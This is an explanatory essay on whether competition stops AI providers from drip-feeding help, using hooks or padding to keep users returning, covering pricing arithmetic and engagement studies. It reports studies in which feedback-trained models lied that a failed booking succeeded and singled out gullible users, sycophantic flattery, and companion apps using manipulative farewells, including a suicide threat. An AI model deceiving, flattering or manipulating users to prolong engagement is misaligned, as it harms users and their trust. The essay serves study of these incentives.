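# Would market competition stop AI providers from rationing help to keep users returning?

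## What counts as rationing help, and what should competition do about it?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer requests in ordinary language, and the companies that run them, the providers, shape how much of an answer arrives at once. For example, a user pastes in a household budget whose totals are wrong because two formulas are broken, and asks the assistant to repair it. The assistant corrects one formula, says another column also has a problem, and offers to fix that too "if you want". The user writes "yes please" and gets the second fix a minute later. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* names a spreadsheet check among the first uses people found for ChatGPT at work. In March 2026, OpenAI promised users fewer endings like the assistant's offer here, according to a summary of its release notes by the news site Particle.news.

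Rationing help means giving a user less complete or slower help than the provider could profitably give, in order to earn more from that user later. One form is drip-feeding, in which the provider spreads over several exchanges help that it could have given in one. For example, the budget took two sessions when one would have been enough. A session is one exchange, or a short run of exchanges, that the provider pays to serve. A provider can also ration by giving a single thin answer, so that the user has to come back when the spreadsheet breaks again. The word "profitably" excludes ordinary thrift, such as declining to spend $20 of computing on a question worth 50 cents to the user.

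*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable habits in AI systems, uses a model to judge conversations. The model's instructions list one sign that is close to rationing help, "deliberately withholding information that could be given at once". But they also count guilt-tripping and a cheerful "come back anytime", which may prolong a relationship without holding back any help.

### Limits, questions, hints and refusals

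Much incomplete help is not rationing. Providers cap the number of messages a user may send because every reply uses computing time. Users can read the cap before signing up, and it applies equally to finished and unfinished answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, treats such limits as a fact to weigh when choosing a plan. In one of its examples, a user short of money asks about upgrading, and the approved reply is that the free plan may well be enough, especially for someone who isn't reaching the limits. Caps do make drip-feeding worse for the user, though. Someone with ten messages a day who needs two for each repair can get only five repairs.

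A clarifying question also delays the answer, which is worthwhile when the user's reply changes what the assistant should do. OpenAI wants the assistant to ask before writing a Valentine's card for someone's husband, since a generic card is of little use. If asked about popular colleges in Rochester, it should assume the user means the city in New York, answer, and mention the assumption. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a paper on training models to ask better questions, quantifies this distinction by scoring a whole conversation as F1 − λL, where F1 measures how much of the needed answer the conversation has covered, L is the number of turns, and λ is the penalty per turn. A question that draws out nothing new gets the average final score of conversations continued from that point, minus λ for the wasted turn. "Shall I fix the other column too?" wastes a turn in this way, because the user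 asked for correct totals in the first message.

Hints are harder to classify as rationing or not. The *Model Spec* describes a maths tutor whose developer has told it to guide a 14-year-old towards a solution one step at a time. When the pupil demands the full solution, the assistant is right to keep guiding. So the test has to include whether the slower route serves the user's or the school's goal, as well as what the user wants at that moment. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) applies similar reasoning to adults, saying that ChatGPT should help someone think through "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" rather than answer it outright. But a tutoring firm that charges by the month has a reason to give smaller hints than learning requires, and nobody could tell from one transcript whether it had done so.

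Safety refusals withhold help altogether, usually without promising more later. The *Model Spec* forbids the assistant to refuse unless its rules require it. Needless refusals still happen, but they look more like mistakes than a source of income, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) advertised fewer "unnecessary dead ends" as a product improvement.

### A habit without a plan

A provider can ration help "in order to earn more" even if no manager orders half-answers. Developers shape how a model responds partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many replies, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds more frequent. If the score rises with users' ratings or return visits, any behavior that increases them will become more common, whether or not anyone at the company intended it.

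Reflection, a company that publishes its models for others to download, gives a formula for this in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Let π be the share of replies that show some habit, and g the margin, in standard deviations, by which those replies outscore the alternatives. The log-odds of the habit, L = ln(π/(1 − π)), then change at a rate of roughly

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π),

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. The sign of g settles the direction. A habit that scores slightly better than its alternatives spreads, one that scores worse dies out, and one that makes no difference to the score stays about as common as it was. Reflection fitted the constant on a single training run, and could then forecast from measurements at the start of training whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink.

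A scoring rule can easily penalise a chatbot for finishing a job. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how Chai, an app for chatting with artificial characters, chose its replies. They labelled a reply as engaging if the user wrote back, trained a scoring model on those labels, had the chatbot draft several replies to each message, and sent the one with the highest score. Conversations grew by up to 70% and retention, the share of users still coming back after a given time, by more than 30%. This labelling always counts the last reply in a conversation as a failure, even when the user left satisfied. Chai's customers came for company and amusement, so there was no fix to withhold, but the same labels applied to a spreadsheet assistant would mark down the reply that solved the user's whole problem.

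Training on user ratings can also distort a model's behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down to an update of its GPT-4o model, which then flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company never intended this and that trials with a small group of users had looked good. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found behavior closer to rationing than this flattery was. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Simulated users marked it down for admitting the error, so it learned to lie that the booking had gone through, talk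 the user out of the trip, or ignore the failure and ask for more information. That last reply takes up a turn of the user's time without bringing the ticket any closer, and the model learned it without being told to stall.

The habit can also carry over from training in which it was useful. Reflection trained its model on tasks where a simulated customer left out details and the model had to ask for them. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. To stop this, Reflection added two automatic graders to the reward. One penalised superfluous content such as follow-up questions, and the other penalised "withheld content", which included asking for clarification instead of answering. The unnecessary questions became rarer. Nothing suggests that they earned Reflection money, so they don't count as rationing, but a provider paid by the message would have had less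 reason to look for them.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* forbids its models to pursue revenue or upselling as a goal of their own, and OpenAI says it cares less about time spent than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. That figure doesn't distinguish users who return with a new problem from users who return because the old one was only half solved. If a company uses such a figure to choose which version of a model to keep, half-answers can persist because they bring users back, which is enough to make them rationing even if nobody intended them.

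### What a rival should do

How much a half-answer pays depends on what the user, or someone else, pays for:

- Under a flat subscription the user pays a fixed sum each month, however many sessions the provider has to serve.
- Under a usage price the user pays for each message or each token, the fragment of text in which models read and write.
- Under advertising the user pays nothing, and advertisers pay for the chance to be seen.
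- Under payment per result the user pays once the job is done.

A buyer who pays by usage can estimate the price of a result by dividing total spending by the number of successful tasks. According to Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wants businesses to ask what each successful task costs them, including retries and human review. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) adds that a model with cheaper tokens may need more attempts. A firm that kept such accounts would see drip-feeding as two sessions charged for one repair, but few households keep them.

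The textbook case for leaving the matter to the market goes back to the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who argued in 1883 that two sellers of the same product are enough to drive its price down to cost. If buyers look only at price, the seller who charges a cent less takes every customer. The other seller then undercuts that price, and this continues until another cut would mean a loss.

A provider can win users by offering more complete help, even at a higher price. Suppose each session costs any provider $1 to serve, and a finished repair is worth $5 to the user if it takes one session but $4 if it is spread over two, because the user has to wait. A provider that drip-feeds the repair over two sessions charges $3 for the whole job. It spends $2 and keeps $1, and the user comes out $1 ahead. A rival then offers the complete repair in one session for $3.90. The user comes out $1.10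 ahead and switches, while the rival spends $1 and keeps $2.90. Other providers can undercut that offer until the price of a complete repair falls to $1. Drip-feeding at that price would lose money, since two sessions cost $2.

The argument also works with other figures. Let V and C be the value and cost of full help, v and c the value and cost of rationed help, and p the price of rationed help. A rival that charges slightly less than p + (V − v) for full help leaves the user better off and earns almost (V − C) − (v − c) more per customer than the rationing provider. This difference is $2 in the example, and it is positive whenever the missing help is worth more to the user than it costs to supply.

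The same calculation applies to the rationing provider itself. If its users were all alike and could see exactly what they got, it would do better to finish the job and charge accordingly, even without a rival. Where rationing persists, the first explanation to check is that something hides the shortfall from users or keeps the price from adjusting.

### Which users can see the shortfall

Real markets seldom reach Bertrand's result. Products differ, sellers run short of capacity and buyers stick with names they know, and all of this holds for AI assistants. The argument that competition prevents rationing also assumes that users notice when help falls short and can compare providers on this, which in the budget case means giving the same file to two assistants. It assumes that users can leave without losing much, but an accountant may have a year of files and instructions stored with one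 provider. Finally, it assumes that users want the help that does them good. A user who enjoys a chatty exchange in instalments more than a terse, complete reply will knowingly reward a provider that rations help.

Economists call a buyer naive if they ignore or underestimate a hidden cost when choosing a seller. A sophisticated buyer anticipates the cost and avoids it where possible. Suppose two assistants each charge $1.50 a session, but one drip-feeds its help so that a repair takes two sessions. The naive user sees equal prices and picks either. The sophisticated user compares $3 a repair with $1.50, or stays with the drip-feeder and starts by asking it to "fix every error in one reply". A spreadsheet expert can still be naive if they have never counted the sessions.

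A provider can treat naive and sophisticated users differently. Williams and colleagues also tested a chatbot that gave therapy-like advice. They made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible to manipulation and gave those users backgrounds that hinted at gullibility or dependence. The model learned to identify them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Susceptibility to manipulation is a cruder trait than naivety about costs, and the users were language models. Still, the experiment suggests that a model could learn to hold back help only from users who won't notice, so that neither reviewers nor sophisticated customers would encounter the rationing.

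How well users can notice rationing depends on the kind of help. In 1970 the economist Philip Nelson distinguished between search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying, and experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. Others later added credence goods, whose worth stays uncertain even after use. Car repairs are the standard example, because the mechanic who finds the fault also sells the repair. An assistant offers all three kinds. Its monthly price and message cap are search goods. The repaired budget is an experience good, because the user can see whether the totals now add up, and a user who asks for such repairs every week will soon learn which assistant finishes them.

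A tenant who asks an assistant for the unusual clauses in a lease is buying a credence good. If the lease has six and the assistant lists four, the answer looks complete, and the tenant may well give it a thumbs-up. A rival that would have listed all six wins this customer only if the tenant gives the same lease to both assistants, or pays a lawyer to read it.

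## Do AI assistants hold back help to keep people talking?

On 16 March 2026 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models behind ChatGPT. In a one-sentence entry in its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company promised a better follow-up tone and less "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…".

These phrases affect a user differently. "If you want…" may only invite the user to continue after a complete answer. "You'll never believe…" appeals to curiosity and may prolong the conversation. "I can tell you these three things that…" is closest to drip-feeding, because it offers information the model could have given immediately. Whether the model has held back help depends on what the user requested. If the user asked why their budget's totals were wrong, leaving out the three broken formulas holds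 back help, but leaving out three tips on saving for a holiday does not. Researchers have measured invitations and longer conversations far more often than missing help.

OpenAI gave no reason for the change and no figure for how often its model had written teasers. Other entries from those weeks suggest that users disliked roundabout responses. On 3 March, OpenAI credited user feedback for changes to the same model's tone and flow, and two days later it advertised GPT-5.4 Thinking as needing "less back and forth". In February it had promised that GPT-5.2 Instant would more reliably put the most important information first.

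OpenAI had also denied the motive that teasers suggest. "We're not trying to maximize the time you spend with ChatGPT," it wrote in 2025, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*. The headline's "no longer" is the outlet's reading, since the quoted sentence doesn't mention an earlier policy. But the following March, teasers were common enough that OpenAI announced it was reducing them.

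The update mildly supports trusting the market, because a provider changed an irritating behavior that its users could see. But OpenAI's sentence is compatible with two outcomes. The model could include the three things it would have hinted at, or it could leave them out without mentioning them. In the second case, the user gets no more help than before and loses the hint that more was available.

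### Counting hooks

*EUDAIMONIA* provides the broadest count of such habits in current models. It tested 26 models on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 checked each reply against the rules that the message might lead a model to break, for a total of 3,147 checks per model. One of the nine rules forbids engagement hooks, which are tactics that extend a conversation or encourage a return beyond what the user asked for. Claude found a hook in 49.3% of the replies it checked for one.

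The 49.3% figure covers only messages that had already drawn a hook from ChatGPT or another older model, so it doesn't mean half of all chatbot replies contain one. It mostly captures invitations to continue, some as harmless as a warm goodbye, rather than missing help. A reply breaks the rule if it shows any one of eight signs, and withholding information is only part of one of them. The researchers also set out to collect small talk and personal conversation, and their filters discarded programming, editing and factual questions, so a case like a half-repaired spreadsheet could hardly have entered the test.

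The figure is rough even as a count of invitations. GPT-5.4 judged the same replies and flagged 79.3% of them. In a sample of 20 replies, pairs of human readers agreed about hooks 95% of the time. Claude agreed with the readers in 82.5% of comparisons and GPT-5.4 in only 57.5%, so Claude's lower figure is more trustworthy. When the researchers paraphrased users' messages without changing their meaning, the verdict on hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other rule.

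Grok 4.7 used hooks least often, at a rate more than 50 percentage points below the worst model's. All the models answered the same messages, so evidently a friendly conversation doesn't require hooks, and developers can reduce them if they want to. In conversations where ChatGPT's first reply broke no rule but a later one did, hooks were the most common breach the filters found (126 of 273).

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reported a higher figure. It tested 14 models from 2024 or earlier and found "user retention" in 77% of the conversations meant to provoke it, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. The paper used "user retention" to mean attempts to foster a sense of friendship, for instance by answering as if the chatbot were human. A chatbot can do this and still give all the help the user asked for. The study also collected only one reply to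 each prompt and involved no real users. The figure therefore measures behavior that might encourage longer conversations, but doesn't show that the models withheld help or that conversations became longer.

An assistant can also waste a user's time by saying too much. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use the term "interaction padding" for replies so wordy, or so full of follow-up questions, that they prolong the exchange unnecessarily. They interviewed 34 chatbot users aged 18 to 29 and showed them pairs of replies to the same request, one of which contained a manipulative pattern. In the padding example, the assistant gave the correct fix for a simple coding bug in the middle of a long explanation. Nineteen participants called the long reply manipulative, while 31 objected to a different example in which an assistant slipped product recommendations into advice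 about sleep. One participant said the padded reply was "just wasting my time". Others thought its length made it thorough, or saw nothing wrong because it contained the answer.

The interviewers asked participants directly whether either reply felt manipulative, and participants could compare the padded reply with a concise one. People using an assistant at home get neither the question nor the comparison, so a smaller share of them probably notice padding. Padding prolongs an exchange without withholding anything, and it can raise the bill for users who pay by the token.

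Shi and colleagues did not treat an offer of further help as suspicious in itself. In one of their scenarios, a user has stopped taking medication. The reply they wrote as the harmless alternative urges the user to see a doctor, then adds, "If you'd like, I can help you look up trusted resources". OpenAI's list of teasers includes almost the same opening words. But in this reply the important advice comes before the offer, so a user who stops reading before the offer still gets it.

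### When the user says goodbye

The strongest evidence that a chatbot's wording can keep people from leaving comes from companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai. These apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an artificial character, and earn money through subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to a chatbot, which gives the app a chance to respond before they leave. People said goodbye in 23% of conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% on two newer systems, and did so more often after long conversations.

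The researchers then collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a ready-made line such as "I think I'll log off now", although their abstract calls these real farewells. Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones by tactic. None of the replies from Flourish, a wellness app, were manipulative. Of the other five apps' 1,000 replies, 374 used at least one tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai.

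De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five lines modelled on those the apps use. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

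| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average seconds spent afterwards | Intention to leave the app, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 43 |
| Holding the user back by the arm | 13% | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 | 70 |

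(The shares add up to more than 100% because a reply could use several tactics. The remaining tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3% and was not part of the experiments.)

Every tactic kept people chatting longer than the neutral farewell did. The promise of one more thing kept them about six times as long and drew an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.2 after the neutral farewell. Participants then rated how they had felt when Jessie replied, and the researchers estimated which feelings accounted for the extra activity. Curiosity explained part of the effect of "one more thing" on time, messages and words. Anger explained part of the extra messages and words for all five tactics but none of the extra time, so angry users may have sent a quick protest and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra activity. These estimates are weaker evidence than the timings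 because they rely on people's memory of their feelings after the chat.

The conversations support the explanation. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied, 50 for each tactic. Every participant in the sample who received the "one more thing" message showed curiosity, often with a reply like "Sure what is it?". Across all tactics, three quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, even when the character had just grabbed them by the arm.

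In a further experiment with 1,160 American adults, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so people didn't need to grow attached to Jessie first. Compared with a plain goodbye, the promise raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. Participants stayed the extra minutes because they were curious.

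People who read the begging or restraining lines were much more inclined to leave the app. Those who read "One more thing" rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but they were no more inclined to leave. This may be partly because the neutral farewell was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which could have put people off too. The experiment also measured what people said about an imaginary app, not actual cancellations.

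If the result carries over to real customers, it weakens the argument that competition will eliminate such habits. A rival can attract users who resent a chatbot's attempts to keep them talking, but it has much less to offer users who don't mind them. The hook that participants minded least is also the one most like drip-feeding, since the chatbot mentions a piece of information and makes the user ask for it. However, Jessie was not withholding an answer to anyone's question. The experiment shows that promising information can prolong a conversation, and the promised information is more valuable to the user when an assistant stops halfway through a repair.

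People who have spent months with a companion describe stronger pressure than a scripted test can produce. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Their companions coaxed them into further conversation, claimed to need their care and baited them into arguments. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The excerpts confirm that customers receive such messages outside a laboratory. But the researchers recruited through online forums and approached people who had already posted about their experiences, so the interviews cannot establish how common the messages are. The interviews also document pressure to prolong a relationship rather than rationing of help, since these users wanted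 company and the companions gave them too much of it.

### Design, training, thrift or usefulness

Companion apps earn more when people use them more, so the obvious suspicion is that companies deliberately design them to keep users from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues point to Flourish, a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit), which sold no premium extras and never used a manipulative farewell. But Flourish is only one app, and unlike the others, it was built for mental health. Among the other five, the source of revenue doesn't predict the behavior well. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, yet PolyBuzz and Talkie manipulated users the most and Chai the least. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so some of the manipulation may come from their choices rather than the company's.

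The evidence that developers deliberately try to keep people talking is weaker for general assistants. Kran and colleagues write that some models are "explicitly designed" to favor their developers' products, but they observed only the models' replies, which can't show what a developer intended. Anyone can download Llama 3 70B, the model with the highest rate of user retention in their results. When another company runs it, that company collects any payment for an extra message, and Meta, the model's developer, gets at most a share. Meta also uses its models in its own apps, so it has some incentive to keep people talking, but that doesn't explain well why Llama 3 70B had a higher rate than the models OpenAI and Anthropic sell by subscription.

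Training on ratings or on users' replies could produce hooks without anyone planning them, just as Reflection's model picked up unnecessary questions. In the farewell experiment, "one more thing" drew about 15 times as many messages as a friendly goodbye, so a system that rewards whatever makes users write back would favor it. This account doesn't easily explain Chai's results. Chai had reported choosing replies by whether users answered them, yet its characters had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five. Chai may have changed its method between 2023 and the audit. Goodbyes may also have been too rare in its data to matter, since most of the replies scored in a conversation come from the middle of it.

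Providers also have an incentive to keep answers short to save on computing, even if they aren't trying to bring users back. Suppose each session costs the provider $1. Including an optional extra in the first reply, such as a chart of the month's spending, adds 40 cents, while supplying it later takes another $1 session. Offering the chart is then cheaper than including it if fewer than 40% of users accept. If one user in ten wants it, the offer costs an average of 10 cents per user instead of 40, and the other nine don't get a chart they didn't want.

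Fixing the second broken formula is different because the user has already asked for it. If nine in ten users accept an offer to fix it later, waiting costs the provider an average of 90 cents, compared with 40 cents for fixing it right away. A provider that charged a flat subscription and cared only about saving money would fix both formulas at once. Saving money can therefore explain offers of extras and thin answers that nobody follows up, but it doesn't explain well why an assistant would divide up work that nearly every user will come back for.

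When a change both saves money and pleases users, an outsider cannot tell why the provider made it. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on an answer at its Standard and Light settings, saying that users preferred faster responses. Less thinking also uses less computing. OpenAI cut the Standard setting slightly again on 3 February. The January change had also mistakenly shortened the Extended setting, which users choose when they want more thought, and OpenAI restored it only on 4 February. For more than three weeks, those users received less effort than the setting had given them before. OpenAI corrected and disclosed the error, but it shows that a provider can reduce the work behind an answer without changing the setting's label.

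Some offers of further help are useful. A user may not know that the assistant can draw a chart, and may prefer a short answer with a choice of directions to a page covering all of them. Users complain about both padding and teasers, and a developer who reduces one can increase the other. In May 2026 OpenAI promised that GPT-5.5 Instant would give fewer overly long responses and pace its practical help better. Giving a recipe one step at a time helps someone who is cooking with wet hands, but it needlessly delays the answer for a user who only wanted the list of ingredients.

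A direct test for withheld help would give an assistant a task whose complete answer is known, such as a budget with six broken formulas. The tester would count how many formulas the assistant repairs in its first reply, then give the same file to a fresh copy and tell it to fix everything at once. An assistant that repairs two by default and six when asked could have helped more the first time. Neither *EUDAIMONIA* nor *DarkBench* includes such a comparison. Both also tested models without the private instructions that companies add in their own products, and those instructions might include an order to keep users talking.

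That test still wouldn't establish the provider's motive. To call the shortfall rationing, an investigator would need to know whether one version of the model finished more tasks in the first reply, whether another brought more people back, and which one the provider kept. Records of how often users accept an "if you want" offer would also help show whether these offers reduce or increase the amount of computing used. Providers run the relevant experiments. OpenAI says it sets thinking time through ongoing trials that balance the quality of answers against their speed, but its release notes don't include the results.

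## Under which prices does holding back help pay?

Suppose a provider tests two versions of its model, one that gives full help and one that drip-feeds it. To choose between them, it has to compare what a customer is worth under each, and that depends on how the customer pays. Let m be the monthly margin, meaning what the customer pays in a month minus the cost of serving them, and r the retention rate. The customer brings in m in the first month, stays for a second with probability r and for a third with probability r², and so on. Altogether the customer is worth

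m + mr + mr² + … = m/(1 − r).

At 90% monthly retention, customers stay for ten months on average, so each is worth ten times the monthly margin. This calculation ignores interest and assumes that a customer is equally likely to leave in any month.

### One user, four ways of paying

Suppose a user has 30 problems a month, and each session costs the provider $0.10. Full help takes one session per problem, and drip-feeding takes three. If the user pays a flat monthly fee of $20, full help costs $3 and leaves a margin of $17, so the customer is worth $170 at 90% monthly retention. Drip-feeding costs $9 and leaves $11, so it pays only if retention rises above about 93.5%, which means over a third fewer customers leaving each month. An assistant that stretches one session's work over three seems more likely to drive customers away. Chai did raise retention by choosing replies that kept people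 talking, but its users came for conversation rather than help with problems.

If the same user instead pays $0.15 a session, the monthly margin is $1.50 with full help and $4.50 with drip-feeding. Drip-feeding is then more profitable unless monthly retention falls below 70%, so the provider could lose nearly three times as many customers each month and still earn more than with full help. But the user's monthly bill triples, from $4.50 to $13.50, and they may bring fewer problems. If they bring fewer than ten a month, the provider earns less than it would from full help, even if nobody leaves.

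Advertising works like a usage price when a session earns more than it costs, since each extra session is another chance to show an ad. If a session brings in only $0.08 and costs more than that, drip-feeding the help over three sessions triples the loss. Advertisers are also unlikely to value three sessions about the same broken budget three times as much as one. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that by the end of August they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, but that total doesn't show whether a typical session covers its cost.

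| How the user pays | Monthly margin, full help | Monthly margin, drip-feeding | Retention above which drip-feeding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $20 | $17.00 | $11.00 | 93.5% |
| $0.15 a session | $1.50 | $4.50 | 70% |
| Ads earning $0.12 a session | $0.60 | $1.80 | 70% |
| Ads earning $0.08 a session | −$0.60 | −$1.80 | never |
| $0.50 a solved problem | $12.00 | $6.00 | 95% |

(Retention under full help is 90% in every row.)

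In every case in the table where full help is profitable, drip-feeding earns more than full help if it multiplies the margin by more than it multiplies the share of customers who leave each month.

The example probably overstates the cost of drip-feeding, because a follow-up can be cheaper to serve than a first request. A model has to process the whole conversation before each reply, but the provider can cache, or store, the text it has already processed. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, ran a small model on a laptop and found that a request with about 65,000 tokens of history cost 237 times less when the history was cached. Caching doesn't make the new reply cheaper to write, so the saving on an ordinary follow-up is smaller. If each follow-up costs $0.03 instead of $0.10, drip-feeding pays when retention exceeds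 91.1% under the flat fee or 42% under the usage price.

### When the user needs help only once

Someone with 30 problems a month has a reason to stay after each one is solved. Someone who subscribes to settle one dispute with a landlord will cancel when it is over, unless they forget. Suppose the assistant could explain the letter, the formal complaint and the court claim in a single session. The provider would earn one $20 fee minus $0.10 in costs, or $19.90. If the assistant instead explains one step a month, and half of the unfinished customers give up each month, the provider earns an average of $19.90 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about $34.80 per customer.

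Under a flat fee, drip-feeding pays here however many customers give up, as long as some of them pay for a second month. Good help no longer brings in more monthly fees, because customers cancel once the job is done. Full help can be the better choice for the provider only if it brings in income from outside the subscription, such as from a satisfied customer who comes back next year or recommends the assistant to a friend. In this example, that income would have to be about $15. Under the usage price, the provider has much less to gain from drip-feeding, since it earns 5 cents from full help and at most 15 cents from drip-feeding.

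### Flat fees and cheaper help

With regular customers, a flat fee gives the provider a reason to save on each session. Suppose a weaker model would cost $0.04 a session instead of $0.10. For the user with 30 problems, switching saves $1.80 a month and is worthwhile unless retention falls below about 88.9%. For a user with 150 problems, full help costs $15 of the $20 fee and leaves $5. The weaker model raises that margin to $14, so switching is worthwhile unless retention falls below 72%. A flat fee therefore gives the provider the strongest reason to weaken help for the heaviest users, who may also be the quickest to notice.

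Providers limit this problem openly by capping use. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) compares the plans on sale in May 2026. When subscribers reached their limit, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, stopped, while ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, switched them to a weaker model. GitHub Copilot charged for extra use at a published rate, so its heavier customers paid partly by usage. A hard stop can leave work half done. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) report complaints from users who spent much of their allowance on responses that the limit then cut off.

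A cap also affects the profit from drip-feeding. With a limit of 60 sessions, the drip-fed user runs out after 20 problems, so the provider spends $6 and keeps $14, which is still less than the $17 from full help. But suppose the provider also sells a $100 plan that solves all 30 problems at once, for a margin of $97. If retention stays the same, drip-feeding on the $20 plan earns more than full help once about 3.6% of its users upgrade. This is rationing in the strict sense, but it works only on people who don't realise that a rival's $20 plan would be enough.

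### Usage prices and hidden reasoning

Software developers mostly pay AI providers by the token. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) points out that an AI agent paid this way gains from being wordy and from "overthinking" simple problems. It can also gain by secretly using a cheaper model. The bill usually includes reasoning, the text a model writes before answering. Users may not see this text and can't easily check its length.

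Competition may not correct this, even when users know exactly how good each offer is. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two providers who each charge 25% more than their costs. The user values every percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. The first provider can reason briefly, which costs it $0.25 and gives 70% accuracy, or at length, which costs it $1 and gives 90% accuracy. After paying, the user is $1.09 better off with the brief version and $0.55 better off with the long one. The other provider's best offer would leave the user only $0.38 better off, so the first provider wins the customer either way. It picks the long version because that earns it 25 cents instead of 6.

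In this model, a provider only has to beat the runner-up, and it can use any lead to sell computing that isn't worth its cost. In experiments with Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, Artola Velasco and colleagues found the market up to 19% inefficient, measured by comparing the combined benefit to users and providers with the best achievable.

The waste in the example depends on the fixed 25% margin. If the first provider could set any price for an answer, it could sell the brief version for just under $1.03 and keep about 77 cents. It would keep at most 42 cents from the long version. Charging for the answer instead of the computing would remove the waste, but the provider would keep nearly all of the gain until a closer rival appeared.

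Feng and Stiller (2026) found in *Who Pays for Thinking?* that a fixed price can lead to too little computing. They compared fixed pricing with token billing for a service that writes either one or eight candidate programs and delivers the first to pass its tests. On 106 programming tasks, run one at a time, going from one candidate to eight multiplied the token bill by 7.7 to 8.7 but the cost of computing by only 1.3 to 2. They then calculated which option would be more profitable if the fixed price equalled the average of the two token bills and the cloud company running the model received half the revenue. For two versions of the model Qwen3.8, the suppliers would choose eight candidates under token billing and one under the fixed price, apart from a tie in one run.

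For one of those versions, the seven additional candidates produced 19 more correct programs and 8 more faulty ones. If errors and waiting do the user no harm, the extra computing is worthwhile once a correct program is worth about 10 cents. If every faulty program does a dollar of damage, the threshold rises to 52 cents, and waiting raises it further. Users who value a correct program above the threshold get too little computing under the fixed price, so a professional programmer would probably be better off with token billing. Someone with a hobby project would probably be better off with the fixed price, because token billing leads to too much computing for users below the threshold.

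Users can sometimes set the amount of reasoning themselves. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a provider that chooses a price per token and a default reasoning budget. The user can accept the default, choose another budget or leave. In this model, the default changes how much reasoning users buy only if they value the convenience of not choosing.

Even a small convenience can lead users to accept a default amount of reasoning that they wouldn't choose themselves. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1 to the user, and reasoning can raise the chance of one by up to 40 percentage points, with each 1,000 tokens closing 63% of the remaining gap. Tokens cost $10 a million, and the user values the time spent waiting for them at another $10 a million. Under the model's formulas, this user would choose about 3,000 tokens. But if avoiding the bother of changing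 the default is worth one cent to them, they will accept any default from about 2,100 to 4,200. A provider that profits from every token has a reason to set the default near the top of that range. The model also assumes that users know how quickly accuracy improves with reasoning. Most people don't, so real defaults could be even further from what they would choose.

### Making the cheap plan worse

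In 1996 the economists Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee described "damaged goods", products that a seller deliberately makes worse to sell cheaply alongside the full version. One of their examples was an IBM laser printer that was nearly identical to a more expensive model, but IBM had made it print at half the speed.

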